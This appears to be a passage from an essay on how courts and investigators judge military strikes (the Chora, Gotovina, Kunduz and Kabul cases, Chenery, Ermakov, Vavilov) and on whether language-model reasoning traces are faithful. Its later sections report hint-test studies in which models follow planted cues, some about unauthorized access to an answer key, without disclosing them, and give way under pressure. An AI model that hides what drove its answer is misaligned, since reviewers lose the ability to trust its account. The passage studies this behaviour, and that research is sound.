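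The ministry said that vital evidence must have gone missing or been destroyed, according to Airwars, while the survivors' lawyers argued that it had probably never existed. Under the court's reasoning, the explanation made no difference because the state could not produce the evidence. The minister announced that the state would accept the judgment and not appeal in a letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2023).

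The judgment does not show that the commander acted in bad faith. An officer on the spot might have had a good reason that nobody wrote down, such as a fresh radio report of gunfire from the compound. The state would still have lost, because fifteen years later it could not have proved that reason.

### Gotovina and the 200-metre rule

In criminal trials, gaps in the record usually help the accused. Ante Gotovina commanded Croatian troops in Operation Storm, the August 1995 offensive that recaptured the Krajina region from Croatian Serb forces. On 2 August he ordered his artillery to strike the enemy's front line, command posts and firing positions, and to put Knin and three other towns "under artillery fire". The prosecution argued that the shelling was indiscriminate and was part of a plan to drive out Serb civilians. An ICTY trial chamber agreed in 2011 and sentenced him to 24 years.

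The army's artillery reports were sometimes incomplete or in code, so the trial judges inferred what the gunners had aimed at from where the shells had landed. If a shell fell within 200 metres of a legitimate target, they assumed that the gunners had aimed at it. They counted every impact farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

The ICTY appeal judgment (2012) notes that no witness had proposed a figure of 200 metres. A Dutch artillery expert said that when a 155-millimetre gun fires from 14.5 kilometres, internal factors could shift its shells by up to 55 metres in range, and each outside factor, such as wind or air temperature, could shift them by a further 18 to 60 metres. Gotovina's chief of artillery gave an error of up to 75 metres for a 130-millimetre gun at 26 kilometres. A UN officer with artillery experience thought it acceptable for a first shot to land within 400 metres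 of the target.

The guns that fired on Knin were 25 to 27 kilometres away, much farther than in the expert's example, and shells scatter more widely at longer range. The trial judges had applied the same 200-metre limit to all four towns, although firing distances varied by as much as eight kilometres.

The ICTY's *Judgement Summary* records that the appeal judges unanimously rejected the way the trial chamber had derived its figure, but split three to two over what followed from that. The majority held that, without a reliable margin of error, it could not exclude the possibility that the gunners had aimed every shell at a legitimate target. Some shells that landed far from any fixed target in Knin might have been meant for moving vehicles, since Serb tanks and trucks had passed through the town and one shell had hit a police car. The prosecution had to rule out that possibility and had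 not done so.

Most of the other evidence had depended on the 200-metre rule. The chief of artillery had testified that the order to shell the towns referred to previously identified military targets inside them. The trial judges had disbelieved him because so many shells had landed far from such targets, but the majority found that this reason was no longer valid. A transcript of a planning meeting two days before the order quoted Gotovina as saying that, if ordered to strike Knin, "we will destroy it in its entirety in a few hours". The majority thought he might have been describing his army's capability rather than its intentions.

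The appeals chamber acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant, Mladen Markač. The majority found that the evidence left reasonable doubt, not that the shelling was lawful. It did not need to decide what Gotovina had honestly believed. In an appeal brief published by the ICTY (2011), his lawyers had argued that the trial judges should have asked whether he acted within the limits of honest judgment, the formula from the Rendulic case. The majority left this and the other remaining arguments against the findings on the shelling undecided because it had already rejected those findings.

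### The American investigations in Kunduz and Kabul

Armed forces that investigate their own strikes usually have more evidence than the damage at the site. In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. The crew believed it was firing on a different building, a few hundred metres away, that the Taliban had seized. Military investigators interviewed more than 65 people. Their report ran to over 3,000 pages, and US Central Command published a redacted version in April 2016.

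The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing, and did not have the hospital's position. Equipment failures then cut the aircraft's data link. When the crew entered the correct coordinates for the Taliban building, the aircraft's sensors pointed to an open field, so the crew searched for a building that matched a spoken description and settled on the hospital. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters. Staff there had access to a list of protected sites that included the same location, but nobody noticed the match.

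The investigators concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. Central Command therefore denied that the strike was a war crime, a term it reserved for intentional acts. Nasu cites the case as an example of human error and equipment failure that did not amount to a war crime. The investigators also found that some personnel had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary measures, but none faced criminal charges. The crew's mistake was not treated as a crime because it was sincere, but that did not excuse the failure to check, which investigators could establish by comparing two sets of coordinates.

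A drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 led to no finding of a breach. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing another attack, then destroyed it in a courtyard with a missile that killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organization and had been loading water containers.

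General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, at first called the strike righteous. The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after *The New York Times* traced Ahmadi's day through security-camera footage and interviews with his colleagues.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, then reviewed the video and intelligence and interviewed 29 people. In November he reported no violation of the law of war. He found that those involved had sincerely believed the car was a threat, and that their interpretation was mistaken but not unreasonable. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already thinks. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought viewers could easily have missed the child at the time. The Pentagon did not punish anyone.

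Said was right to distinguish what someone who knows where to look can see in the footage from what people could see as they watched it live. But his full report remained classified, so outsiders could not properly test whether the crews should have noticed the child or whether the eight hours of video justified their confidence.

### Recordings and later testimony

In these cases reviewers gave most weight to records made at the time that the person under investigation could not alter, and used them to test that person's later statements. The Strasbourg judges trusted the thermal images from Kunduz because investigators had secured them immediately and the colonel had no control over them. His statement, which he wrote knowing that the strike was under scrutiny, needed corroboration from the images.

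However, a contemporaneous record does not automatically override later testimony. The order of 2 August 1995 was certainly authentic, but experts could read it either as an order to shell whole towns or as an order to hit military targets within them. The prosecution had to rule out the second, innocent reading, and the chief of artillery's testimony helped prevent that, even though he had every reason to defend his own work.

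Missing evidence in a record is harder to interpret. The German prosecutor found no sign in the radio traffic that the colonel expected civilian casualties, and he took this as support for the colonel's account. The Dutch logbooks did not adequately show that the Taliban were using the compound when the bombs fell, and the court held this against the state. The two decisions are consistent because the criminal charge required positive evidence of guilty intent, while the Dutch state needed positive evidence that it had a military target.

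### Judging an attack by its effects

Nasu, who teaches law at West Point, distinguishes between how commanders and outside reviewers apply the same law. In operations, commanders use it to guide a decision they have yet to make. In adjudication, outsiders apply it to a finished attack to assign blame or award compensation, usually without the information the commander had.

An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are, but at a criminal trial, doubt about the victim's status favours the accused. Nasu objects when reviewers turn the battlefield presumption into a rule of evidence and treat the dead as civilians unless the attacker proves otherwise.

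Nasu mainly objects to reviewers inferring a breach from an attack's effects. The Goldstone Report, a UN inquiry into Israel's military operation in Gaza in 2008–09, treated air strikes on government buildings as deliberate attacks on civilian objects because it found no sign of military use. It judged attacks on police stations disproportionate from the number of civilian deaths. In his view, such reasoning leaves out what the attackers were trying to destroy and what they knew, and it shifts the burden of proof because a government must disclose operational information to clear itself.

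Nasu places the Chora judgment in the same group, but it fits poorly because the court asked what information the Dutch forces had rather than reasoning from the number of dead. An operational lawyer would have asked much the same question on the night. The court found no adequate answer in the forces' own logbooks. Nasu also cites a joint investigation by the UN mission and Afghanistan's human rights commission, which accepted that the force used at Chora might have been proportionate. That does not contradict the court's ruling that the state had not shown the compound to be a military objective in the first place. His point about the burden of proof does apply to Chora, because the state lost by failing to substantiate its claims.

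Nasu argues that reviewers should defer to commanders when the reviewers lack military expertise or sufficient information. They should find a breach only if verifiable evidence shows that the target could not have been military, or that the civilian harm could not have been justified. He also recommends looking for patterns, because repeated errors are better evidence of carelessness than a single one. For example, two of four Eritrean sorties against an airfield at Mekele dropped cluster bombs on a civilian neighbourhood instead. The Eritrea–Ethiopia commission could not determine why, but it found that Eritrea had shown a lack of essential care and had failed to take appropriate action afterwards. Looking for patterns is sensible for a long air campaign, but it offers little to people like Hanan, whose complaint concerns one night.

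### Secrecy

One objection to Nasu is that states keep the better evidence secret. Many prohibit sharing military intelligence without authorization. The attack usually destroys physical traces of military use, or the enemy removes them. The ICTY could order governments to hand over documents because the UN Security Council had used its binding powers to create the court, but most international courts have to rely on cooperation. Nasu concedes that without cooperation, outside reviewers "have little choice but to rely on circumstantial evidence".

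If reviewers could not draw conclusions from an attack's effects or from a state's silence, any state could defeat a review by withholding its records. The Eritrea–Ethiopia commission, which Nasu cites as an example of careful adjudication, did not accept that. In a footnote to his discussion of Mekele, he acknowledges that it relied partly on adverse inferences from Eritrea's refusal to provide relevant information.

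States can have honest reasons for secrecy, such as protecting an informant who still lives in the area, but secrecy limits some people's access to evidence more than others'. The German prosecutor had the classified NATO reports on the tanker strike, while Hanan's lawyer could inspect only the unclassified part of the file and received a redacted decision six months after the case had closed. After the hospital strike, MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body under Protocol I. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and neither gave it.

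The argument from secrecy is stronger for compensation than for punishment. A state chooses which records to keep and release, so it is fair to make it pay if it cannot explain a bombing. An officer may have no control over those records, and a court that convicted him because his government withheld a file would be punishing him for the government's decision.

Nasu says that phones and social media give outsiders far more material about attacks than they once had. But he warns that the military use of artificial intelligence leaves the risk of technical errors "outside the scope of adjudication".

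### When the commander's own reasons decided the outcome

The commander's stated reasons decided the German criminal case because the offence depended on what he believed and evidence outside his control fitted his account. The American crews' belief had a similar effect on the question of war crimes, but in the hospital case it did not prevent a finding that the military had broken the law. In the Chora case, the state gave a reason that would have been sufficient if true, but it lost because its records did not support that reason. Gotovina won his case without having to prove his reasons.

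In the invented case of the three-storey building, the model's page could therefore support the officer's claim to have believed that the building was a headquarters with no civilians inside, if a log shows that the officer opened the page before approving the strike. The informant's assurances supported the colonel's claim in much the same way. The German prosecutor checked those assurances by considering whether the informant had been right before, whether the video matched his account and whether the captain had passed his words on correctly. A reviewer could likewise check the page against the system's past performance, the drone footage and the model's original text.

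## Does the law ask for the real cause of a decision or for a good justification?

An attack's legality under the law of armed conflict depends mainly on whether the information available at the time could justify it. What the commander actually thought matters at only a few points, the most important being honest belief. A model's stated reasons might therefore justify a strike even if they played no part in the model's recommendation. Whether a reviewer can accept those reasons depends on what the reviewer is using them for.

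### Three jobs for a stated reason

Stated reasons can show what information someone considered. The page in the invented case mentions drone footage, which suggests that the model had the footage or a description of it, and an officer who read the page knew that such footage existed. Stated reasons can also show which facts made a difference to the decision. And they can show that the decision was justifiable, if the facts are true and together amount to a lawful ground for attack.

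A text can contain a good justification for a decision without recording its real cause, or the reverse. Suppose a commander shells a house out of anger, and a lawyer later writes a memo pointing out that intelligence reports from that morning placed an ammunition store there. The memo may contain a good justification, but it is not evidence of why the commander attacked. If a gunner writes in the logbook that he fired at a house because he disliked its owner, he has recorded the real cause but no justification.

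A reviewer needs different things for different parts of the reasonable commander test. To decide what information was available and whether the staff took feasible precautions, the reviewer needs to know what the staff looked at and what they left unread. To decide whether a reasonable commander could have reached the same conclusion, the reviewer needs a justification. To decide whether the commander's belief was honest, the reviewer needs evidence of what the commander actually thought. This belief is close to the real cause of the decision but not identical, since an officer can sincerely believe that a building is a headquarters and still choose it for some other reason.

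Some official formulas require both honesty and reasonableness. The West Point law professor Scott Sullivan, in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), quotes Canada's position that a commander needs an "honest and reasonable expectation" about what the attack will contribute.

### The argument that faithfulness is irrelevant

Someone defending the use of language models in targeting could argue that a reviewer need not care whether the model's reasons are faithful. The argument has three premises:

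1. An attack decision is lawful if a reasonable commander, using the information available at the time, could have made it.
2. Whether a reasonable commander could have made it depends on the information and the decision, and not on how the people and software involved got from one to the other.
3. Faithfulness concerns only how they got from one to the other.

It follows that unfaithful reasons cannot make a lawful attack unlawful, and that faithful ones cannot rescue an unlawful attack.

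The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is true by definition, so any mistake must be in the first two. There are good arguments for both. In the invented case, suppose the radio intercepts, parked vehicles and footage were all genuine, and the officer checked each of them. The model may have picked the building because of an old target list, or because it came second among five candidates. The evidence that the building is a headquarters is equally good whichever reason is the real one, and it would be strange if a computation nobody relied on made the strike unlawful.

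Other areas of law also disregard the real reasons for a decision. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that the US Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. An appeal court may likewise affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it.

### Honest belief, pretext and bad motives

The first premise leaves out honest belief. An officer who thought the building was an ordinary block of flats and approved the strike anyway cannot rely on what a more conscientious colleague could have concluded from the same page. Here it matters whether the officer's own explanation is true, and Sullivan writes that legality under the law of armed conflict often depends on that.

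This objection applies to the officer's reasons, not directly to the model's. The legal test does not depend on what the model believed, and an officer who trusted an unfaithful reasoning trace may have been sincere. Another of Sullivan's arguments does apply to the software. He cites an American naval handbook's instruction that combatants make "an honest determination" of whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, and argues that this is difficult for a commander who does not know the basis of a system's output.

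I think the answer depends on what the officer relied on.

 

An officer who checked the four facts and based the decision on them did not need to know how the model chose the building. But suppose the officer could not check the informant's report and was swayed by the system ranking this building first. The ranking was then part of the information behind the decision, and its value depended on what produced it. If it came from the old target list, the officer counted an outdated entry as new support. The second premise fails in that case, because how the system got from its information to the ranking is part of what the officer needed to know.

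Pretext is a different problem, in which the decision-maker hides the real reason for a decision by offering one they did not act on. Suppose the officer wants the building destroyed because a newspaper critical of the army has its offices there, and keeps asking the system for military grounds until it produces a convincing page. If the officer does not believe the page, the strike fails the requirement of honest belief. A reviewer who asked only whether the four reasons could justify the strike would miss this. The reviewer might detect it from the log if the officer named the building before the system had recommended anything.

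The argument that a decision's real cause is legally irrelevant is strongest when a commander chooses a lawful target for a bad reason. Suppose the commander correctly believes that a building is a headquarters and expects acceptable civilian harm, but picks it from five candidates because of a grudge against the owner. The strike can still satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality, because they do not mention motive.

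Article 57(3) of Protocol I still limits the choice among the five. An attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage must select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. If a grudge led the commander to choose a target expected to endanger civilians more, a reviewer could establish the breach by comparing the five candidates, without knowing about the grudge.

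A few rules do depend on purpose. Article 51(2) forbids acts of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, so a reviewer applying it has to find out why the attacker acted. The judges in the Galić case treated that offence as violence directed at civilians, so the offence may not cover a strike genuinely aimed at a headquarters.

### Chenery and the census

Courts that review government agencies usually pay much closer attention to stated reasons. The leading American case, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), concerned the managers of a utility holding company, the Federal Water Service Corporation. The managers bought 12,407 of its roughly 159,000 preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganize the company. The Commission found no fraud, but it approved a plan that required the managers to surrender those shares at cost plus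 4 per cent interest. It said it was applying principles of fairness that courts had already established.

The U.S. Supreme Court found that courts had established no such rule. The Commission then argued that its experience of how managers can exploit a reorganization justified the order. The Court accepted that this might justify the order but refused to consider it, because the Court measured the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". Congress had given this judgment to the Commission, and judges who upheld the order on a new ground would be making that judgment themselves.

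The Commission could still supply better reasons by deciding again. It reconsidered the matter, rewrote its rationale and reached the same result, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. The *Chenery* rule therefore prevents an agency's lawyers from raising new arguments in court, but it allows the agency to make a new decision. The rule also does not require the stated ground to be the real cause. If the commissioners had privately acted out of dislike for the managers, the 1943 judgment would not have exposed it.

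The Court did look behind the stated reason in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, decided in June 2019. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a law firm's note on the case, describes this reason as reasonable and reasonably explained, but the Court rejected it because it was contrived.

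The evidence showed that Ross's department had gone to great lengths to get the Justice Department, or any other willing agency, to request the citizenship question. In a passage quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), the Court said that in a typical case an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones, but that here the only stated reason seemed to be invented. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions", according to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019).

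The Court sent the matter back, so Ross's department could have tried again with a different reason. But the Justice Department announced on 2 July that the census form would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The dissenting justices worried that the ruling would invite challenges based purely on pretext, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*.

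An unfaithful reasoning trace from a language model would resemble Ross's explanation, since it would seem sensible but be unconnected with the choice. But it could arise without anyone contriving it. The officer who passed it on might not have known it was wrong, in which case the charge of bad faith would not fit.

### Late reasons in England and Canada

English courts have had to decide what to do when an official admits that the stated reasons for a decision were wrong. Andrei Ermakov asked Westminster council for housing after moving from Greece. In January 1994 the council refused because, it said, he had made himself homeless by leaving accommodation in Greece that he could reasonably have continued to occupy. He went to court, and in June the council's principal homelessness officer gave fundamentally different reasons in a sworn statement. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte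 Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to uphold the decision on the new reasons and quashed it.

Ermakov had not challenged the officer's good faith, so the judges could have accepted the new reasons as the real ones. They still held that late evidence should generally offer "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". An official may correct a slip or clear up an ambiguous phrase. Letting officials replace their reasons entirely would defeat the purpose of giving reasons, which is to tell people why they lost and whether they have grounds for a challenge. It would also encourage careless decisions and require courts to cross-examine officials to find out whether the new reasons were afterthoughts.

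The *Ermakov* judgment concerned a statute that required the council to give its reasons together with its decision. Judges have been more flexible where no such rule applies. In *Nash v Chelsea College Of Art & Design* (2001), the England and Wales High Court considered an art student's appeal over her second-year grades. The college's first letter ignored her main complaint. Three months later the head of the college, who had not sat on the appeal committee, sent fuller reasons, which the judge assumed lawyers had helped to draft. The judge accepted them with considerable hesitation.

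His judgment lists what a court should consider, including whether the new reasons are consistent with the old ones, whether the whole committee held them at the time, how long the committee took to give them and whether litigation had already begun by then. He adds that courts should be more demanding when important human rights are at stake, and that this case was at the lower end of that scale. A late explanation for a bombing would be at the upper end, where courts should be most demanding.

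The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court's *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), in which an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review* reproduces the judgment's key paragraphs, which require judges to examine both the outcome and the reasoning that led to it. Where the law requires reasons, "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". The official must justify it through the reasons given, and even a reasonable outcome cannot stand if the official reached it on an improper basis. Judges need to be able to follow the reasoning, but they should not search it for every small error.

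If the reasons are defective, judges may not repair them. Daly's *One Year of Vavilov* quotes the majority's statement that a court is not to "fashion its own reasons" to support the decision. Courts usually send the case back to the official, who can then give better reasons.

In *Vavilov*, the court also told judges not to work out the range of conclusions open to the official. The reasonable commander test requires a reviewer to do almost exactly that. Although both tests use the word "reasonable", a decision with a sound outcome but bad reasoning can fail the Canadian test and pass the military one.

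### Why military review differs

Protocol I does not require an attacker to give written reasons. A homeless applicant can use the decision letter to challenge the decision, but the people in the basement of the three-storey building get no such letter before the bomb falls. Without an official statement of reasons, a reviewer cannot hold the commander to a fixed text and has to reconstruct the decision from target folders, recordings and interviews.

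The remedies also differ. The American, English and Canadian courts can be strict about late reasons partly because they can send a decision back for the official to make again. A decision to drop a bomb can't be made again after the strike, so a reviewer has to assess the strike that took place, and the commander often gives a first full account of it only afterwards.

In a criminal case, excluding reasons given after the attack could also lead a court to convict an innocent person. If the German colonel's statement from the day after the Kunduz strike was true, it would have been unjust to ignore it because he had not written it down at the time of the strike. The Dutch state lost the Chora case for lack of evidence, not because it gave its reasons late.

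Military reviewers therefore treat a late explanation with suspicion but do not reject it for lateness alone. The factors in the *Nash* judgment are a sensible guide to how much weight to give it. A reason that matches the radio traffic and was given within hours deserves more weight than one that first appeared in a lawyer's letter a year later.

### People also misreport their reasons

One objection to worrying about unfaithful models is that people also give inaccurate accounts of their reasons. If an officer cannot reliably report why he approved a strike, and courts accept his evidence anyway, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

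The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, the researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have played a part, nearly everyone said no. The model that kept choosing option B in the football question did something similar.

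In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which were hints, and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the hints raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

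Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than observing their own thinking. Their answers are right when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. On this account, an officer asked why he approved a strike would probably name an intelligence report, because such reports are a plausible cause of approvals. He would be less likely to mention that the strike was the last one he reviewed in a long shift.

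The studies have limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. The researchers deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and some other factor may have mattered more to them. The paper also grants that people might do better if someone interrupted them in mid-decision or trained them to pay attention. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested knowledge of what caused a decision, whereas introspection is properly about the decision process.

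### The swapped photographs

The stocking study could show that position influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

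Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Independent raters found the reasons given for swapped photographs just as confident, detailed and emotional as those given for real choices. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had. Others repeated some of their original reasons, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

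The effect is more common in some tasks than in others. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 107 of 264 swaps, or about 40 per cent. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) question whether people are blind to the swaps at all. They found that participants' pupils widened after a swap whether or not the participant reported it, in two experiments with 64 people in total. Many participants apparently noticed and did not say so. Some of the comparisons rest on very few people, but this is plausible, since a volunteer may be reluctant to tell an experimenter that something has gone wrong.

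The disagreement matters for a reviewer because it affects whether harder questioning can help. People who really fail to notice have nothing to reveal, but people who notice and go along with the false account out of politeness or embarrassment may tell a good cross-examiner the truth.

### Are officers and models on a par?

These experiments show that a sincere person can give a confident, detailed explanation that is wrong. Reviewers should therefore not assume that an officer's account is accurate and fault the model's reasons for falling short of it. But the findings do not show that officers and models are equally reliable, partly because the law requires officers to answer an easier question.

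The shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them, but they were presumably right that they thought the pair on the right was the best. A reviewer assessing honest belief likewise asks whether the officer believed that the building was a headquarters, not what caused the belief. An officer could be mistaken about why the drone footage seemed convincing and still report truthfully that it did. Choice blindness is more worrying because those participants accepted a false account of what they had chosen, but a strike order usually leaves a record of the choice.

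Reviewers also have evidence beyond the officer's word. The foxholes in Finnmark and the German colonel's calls to his informant are evidence of belief that does not depend on introspection. A court can question the officer under oath and compare his answers with those of the interpreter, the pilots and the legal adviser. The threat of punishment for perjury gives him a reason not to lie, but it cannot correct an honest mistake about his own motives. A commander who fears prison also has a strong reason to slant his account.

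None of this transfers easily to a language model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a version of the choice-blindness experiment on people and models. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI-written answers. In 91 per cent of the 200 trials in which their choice was swapped, they did not notice that they were justifying the answer they had rejected. Fifteen language models did a similar task, and Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other answer. Nine accepted this in no more than 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent.

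Most of the models therefore seem to have done better than the people, but the models could reread their earlier answers, while the people could no longer see the two options side by side. When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false statements. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went from accepting 1.5 per cent of them to 51.7 per cent. For those four models, detecting the error depended heavily on being able to reread their own written reasons.

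Wu also described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their answers. The thirteen models with usable results gave way at a median rate of 91.4 per cent. The best current models are much more advanced than those tested and may give way less often. But if a model abandons correct answers whenever it is challenged, its answers are of little use as evidence, because a reviewer who questioned it about a strike could obtain almost any account.

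A model is easier to investigate than an officer in one respect, because an investigator can test how it responds without a particular piece of information. If the armed force has kept the same version of the model and everything it was given that night, the investigator can remove the old target list from the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. Nobody can rerun the German colonel's decision without the informant's assurances to see whether he still orders the strike.

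## Do reasoning traces show what produced the answer?

A reasoning trace shows part of what produced an answer and often leaves out something that mattered. Researchers can change a model's answer by adding a cue to its input, and often the cue never appears in the trace. Traces are more informative when the model cannot reach the answer without writing out the steps. How often traces omit an important factor varies with the model, the kind of cue and the way researchers score the text.

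### The hint test

The most common experiment asks a model the same question twice. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. It has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say A.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
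3. Keep the case only if the model now answers C.
4. Check whether the second trace mentions the hint as a factor in the answer.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (cases where the hint changed the answer and the trace mentions it) ÷ (all cases where the hint changed the answer)

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, switches to the hinted answer in 120 of them, and mentions the hint in 48 of those traces. The disclosure rate covers only the 120 switches, so it is 48 ÷ 120, or 40 per cent. In the other 72 switches, the model followed the hint without mentioning it. Those are 60 per cent of the switches but only about 14 per cent of all the questions.

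The test works because the researchers planted the hint, so they know one thing that influenced the answer. A reviewer with a trace from a real strike usually lacks that knowledge. In the invented case of the three-storey building, the old target list would be the equivalent of the hint. If removing the list changed the recommendation, an investigator would check whether the page of reasons mentioned it.

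Young set the models to choose the most probable token every time, to reduce the risk that a model switched to C by chance. Even with this setting, the outputs of models on commercial servers can vary a little.

The test excludes cases in which the model keeps its answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept a correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 per cent of instances, and many did not mention the cue then either. That omission is less serious, since the cue did not produce the answer.

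### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They arranged a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' written reasoning gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

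The best-known figures come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Young reports that, in the same study, traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. A longer trace is therefore not a sign of fuller disclosure. Young also reports that rewarding correct answers in training raised the disclosure rate modestly, but the rate then levelled off.

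Barez and colleagues describe an example in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that ended in 4. An analysis of the network's internal operations showed that the model had started from the 4 and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. A reader who saw only the written steps would have thought the model had calculated the answer.

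Young's replication used 498 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the overall disclosure rate was 69.7 per cent. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size did not explain the differences. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which each have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

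The kind of hint also mattered. The table gives Young's rates for five hints, with the same traces scored in two ways. In the first, the model Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace. In the second, a program searched for telltale words and a panel of three models judged the rest.

| What the hint told the model | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
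| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the file label this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young suggests that training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, which would explain the high rates for the last two hints. The first two hints are closer to what a military staff would encounter. A commander's known opinion resembles the professor's, and a system that retrieves its own recommendation from the previous week gets much the same cue as a model told about its earlier answer. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, these two hints had the lowest disclosure rates.

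Young also searched for words about the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers that users see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so brevity may explain much of the gap. Either way, an officer who read only the final answer would usually find no mention of the hint.

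There is less evidence on the leading proprietary models. The LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes a report in which Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models, "making our existing assessments less informative". The post's title disputes that conclusion. If a model switches its answer on only five of 500 questions, each of those five traces changes the disclosure rate by 20 percentage points. Resistance to stray hints is good in a targeting system, but it leaves researchers with few switched answers to study. Claude Opus 4 is also well behind the best models now available.

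### Cues that arrive in files

In most hint tests, the cue is in the user's message. A targeting system would get much of its information from databases and documents that it retrieves through software tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the cue's location matters, using fifteen open-weight models, including some of the largest.

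They asked the models about contested questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included a cue about the user's preferences. The cue was either a plain summary, for example that the user is conservative, or raw material such as emails and browsing history from which the model had to infer the preferences. They put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. For answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

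All fifteen models recorded that decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The first gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Among eleven models that rated how clearly each cue revealed the preference, a gap remained between summaries and raw documents rated about equally clear, so unclear wording did not fully explain the lower rates for raw material.

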